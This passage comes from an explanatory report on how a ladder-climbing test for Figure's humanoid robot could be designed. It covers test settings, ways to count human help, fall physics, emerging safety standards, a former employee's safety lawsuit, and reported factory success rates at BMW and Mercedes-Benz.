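|---|---|---|
| Angle | 65°, 75.5°, 90° | The steady pull on the hands rises from nothing to an estimated 150 N |
| Rung spacing | 25, 30 and 36 cm | American workplace rules allow this range on most ladders |
| Light | Bright, dim, low sun behind the ladder | Glare and darkness can hide thin rungs from the cameras |
| Rung surface | Dry, wet | Water reduces friction at the feet and hands |
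| Load | None, 10 kg backpack | The load pulls the centre of mass away from the ladder |

These settings can be combined in 108 ways, so 300 climbs for each combination would take 32,400 climbs. A smaller test would use 300 climbs in total, with the settings chosen at random for each climb. About half the climbs would be on wet rungs and half on dry ones. With a success rate around 90%, a test of this size would usually detect a ten-point difference between wet and dry rungs, but not a difference of two or three points.

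A test of 300 climbs is manageable. At LadderMan's pace of 3.4 seconds per rung, a robot takes a little over a minute to go up and down ten rungs. If testers need another four minutes to change the ladder and reset the robot, the 300 climbs take about 25 hours.

Five robots should share the climbs, because small differences in cameras, joints and fingertips could affect the results. The testers should pick the robots at random from finished stock, because Figure could otherwise send the five that climbed best in practice. All five should run the same version of the software throughout.

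#### From the floor and back

Each attempt should start and end on the floor, several metres from the ladder. The robot would get onto the ladder, climb ten rungs, step onto a platform, do a simple job, step back onto the ladder and climb down. Scoring each stage separately would show engineers where the robot fails. In Ellenberg's simulations of Hubo+, most failures happened while the robot was getting onto the ladder.

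A useful test would give separate scores for climbing up, stepping off at the top and climbing down, because a robot that can climb up may still fail at either of the others.

Testers should also make the robot miss a rung. They could mount one rung on a motor and move it 2 cm after the climb has begun, so that a robot relying on an earlier measurement puts its hand or foot in the wrong place. DRC-Hubo fell in 2013 because nobody noticed that a hand had missed. A good result would be for the robot to detect the empty hand, keep its other holds, and either try again or climb down safely.

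#### Counting human help

At BMW, Figure counted an intervention whenever a person had to pause or reset the robot, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. A ladder test should also count approving a step, switching the robot into a ladder mode, repositioning one of its hands and steering it by remote control. An instruction given before the start, such as "go up and read the gauge", should not count as an intervention. An outside observer could check the count against a log of every signal sent to the robot.

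A force gauge on the safety line would show whether the line was holding the robot up. Testers could count a climb as assisted if the tension exceeded 20 N, about 3% of the robot's weight.

#### Reporting each task separately

An overall average can hide the result that matters most to a customer. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates for Apptronik's humanoid Apollo. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The average is 64%, but a robot with those skills would often remove the old bulb and then fail to install the new one.

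Figure could run such a test in its own laboratory, where staff already stress-test new hardware and software, according to Sourcery's *First-Ever Full Tour of Figure's Humanoid HQ*. Figure says that most of its failures no longer come from hardware. This makes repeated trials more important, because a load test can find a weak gear but not a control policy that fails on a wet rung. Results from an outside laboratory would be more convincing, because Figure would not decide which ones to publish.

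### Falls and loss of power

The energy of a fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the height. For Figure 03 and a fall of 2 m, that is

61 × 9.8 × 2 ≈ 1,200 joules.

The robot would hit the ground at 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h. If soft coverings and bending parts stopped it over 5 cm, the average force would be about 24,000 N, 40 times its weight. With a 20 kg load, the impact energy would rise to nearly 1,600 joules. The fall would last just over 0.6 seconds, so a person underneath would have almost no time to move.

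Testers should keep people well clear of the ladder and measure how far from its base a falling robot lands. They could drop retired robots from several heights to measure the impact and see whether the battery survives.

Loss of power is a particular problem. When someone presses the emergency stop on many industrial arms, brakes lock the joints and hold the arm in place, but a balancing robot may collapse after an emergency stop. On a vertical ladder, Figure 03's hands would have to keep supplying about 150 N without their motors. Brakes in the fingers, gears that don't turn backwards under load, or a hook-shaped grip could provide that force. WAREC-1's hooks could stay on a rung by their shape alone.

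Testers should cut the power at random moments, including some when the robot has one hand in the air, with a slack line to catch it if it falls. If it stayed on the ladder in 30 cuts out of 30, they could rule out a failure rate above about 10%. They should also check that the robot does not climb when it has too little charge to get down again.

#### Standards for robots that balance

An employer can't yet rely on a certificate for any of this. IEEE (2025), an engineers' professional association, wrote that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stay upright without active control. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* says that the separate standards for robots in fenced work cells and for driverless trucks don't deal properly with a machine that falls over when its balance fails.

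The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, for robots that need active control to stay balanced "and could become unstable in the absence of power". According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. By mid-2026 the draft had reached the committee stage, where national standards bodies comment on it. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a European version began in January 2026.

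Even the finished standard may not help with ladders. The draft applies to robots that travel on the ground, and it excludes the hazards of "traversing a vertical surface". That wording appears to exclude vertical ladders, but it is unclear whether it also excludes leaning ones. The draft doesn't cover homes or nuclear sites either, although the nuclear accident at Fukushima prompted DARPA's ladder contest. A second part, on how to integrate such robots into particular jobs, will follow separately. For now, an employer who wants to use a humanoid on a ladder has to assess the risks largely from first principles, and needs the maker's test results to do so.

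#### The lawsuit over Figure's safety work

This makes the lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, more important. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Gruendel's complaint to a federal court in Northern California alleges that Figure rejected several proposals to reduce risks because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he warned executives. Figure says it fired him for poor performance. Modern Robotics reports that the claims had not gone to trial by early December 2026.

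The complaint concerns blows from a moving robot rather than falls. Kalil writes in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* that the force measurements involved Figure 02, so they don't show how hard Figure 03 can strike. Figure 03 is also lighter than its predecessor and has soft coverings. But climbing makes the issue harder to avoid, because a robot needs strong arms to hold itself on a vertical ladder with one hand. Force limits that protect people on the floor might be too low for the ladder, and the robot would have to apply the right limit in each place.

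### Evidence from car factories

Figure has published much more about its work at BMW than about ladders. Figure 02 ran for more than 1,250 hours in ten-hour weekday shifts and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture, with a tolerance of 5 mm. Figure calls this an 11-month deployment, while BMW Group counts ten months.

The totals allow a rough check on speed. Each work cycle involved three parts, so 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, which matches the 30,000 cars that Figure says the robot helped to build. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds, compared with a target of 84 seconds. The robot may have spent much of the difference waiting for the production line, so the average doesn't prove that it was slow.

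The 99% placement accuracy and zero interventions per shift were targets, and Figure's account doesn't give the rates the robot achieved. With 30,000 cycles, Figure could have stated its success rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. It could also have published how many times the robot fell in its estimated 1.2 million steps.

According to the account, the forearm failed most often. It had to fit three joints into a small space without overheating. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for Figure 03 and removed a circuit board and moving cables. Every pull on a rung passes through the forearm, so testers should record its temperature and count its faults over hundreds of climbs.

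In its current job at BMW, Figure 03 takes unsorted parts from large containers and puts them into a trolley in the order that the assembly line needs them. BMW's announcement in June gave no speed, error rate or number of robots. For a different humanoid model at its Leipzig plant, BMW Group describes testing in stages, with a theoretical evaluation and laboratory tests followed by trial deployments and then a pilot. A ladder programme could follow the same order and leave full-height climbs until last.

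Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a success rate for similar work at Mercedes-Benz. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the laboratory's new robot control model on 10 November. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the model controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2 humanoids at plants in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked loose metal brackets from a bin and placed them in containers, succeeding 96% of the time.

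科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the companies did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line. The number of trials affects how precisely the result measures the true success rate. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, the true rate could be from 80% to 99%, but 480 of 500 would narrow the range to between 94% and 97%. The result also depends on what counts as one attempt. If the 96% success rate is per bracket, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only 66% of the time.

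Still, the Mercedes-Benz result is better evidence than the ladder video, because it comes from real production lines and includes some failures. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real line. A customer can use such a number to estimate how often a worker will have to pick up a dropped bracket.

The same rate would be dangerous on a ladder. Climbing ten rungs takes about 40 hand and foot movements, and a robot that got each one right 96% of the time would complete only 20% of its climbs without an error. To complete 99%, it could make no more than one error in about 4,000 movements, unless it could recover from its mistakes.

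Some customers already make large orders depend on trials. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 Apollo robots into warehouses over four years if trials succeed. A buyer of climbing robots could set the same condition and specify in the contract the ladders, the number of climbs and what counts as human help.
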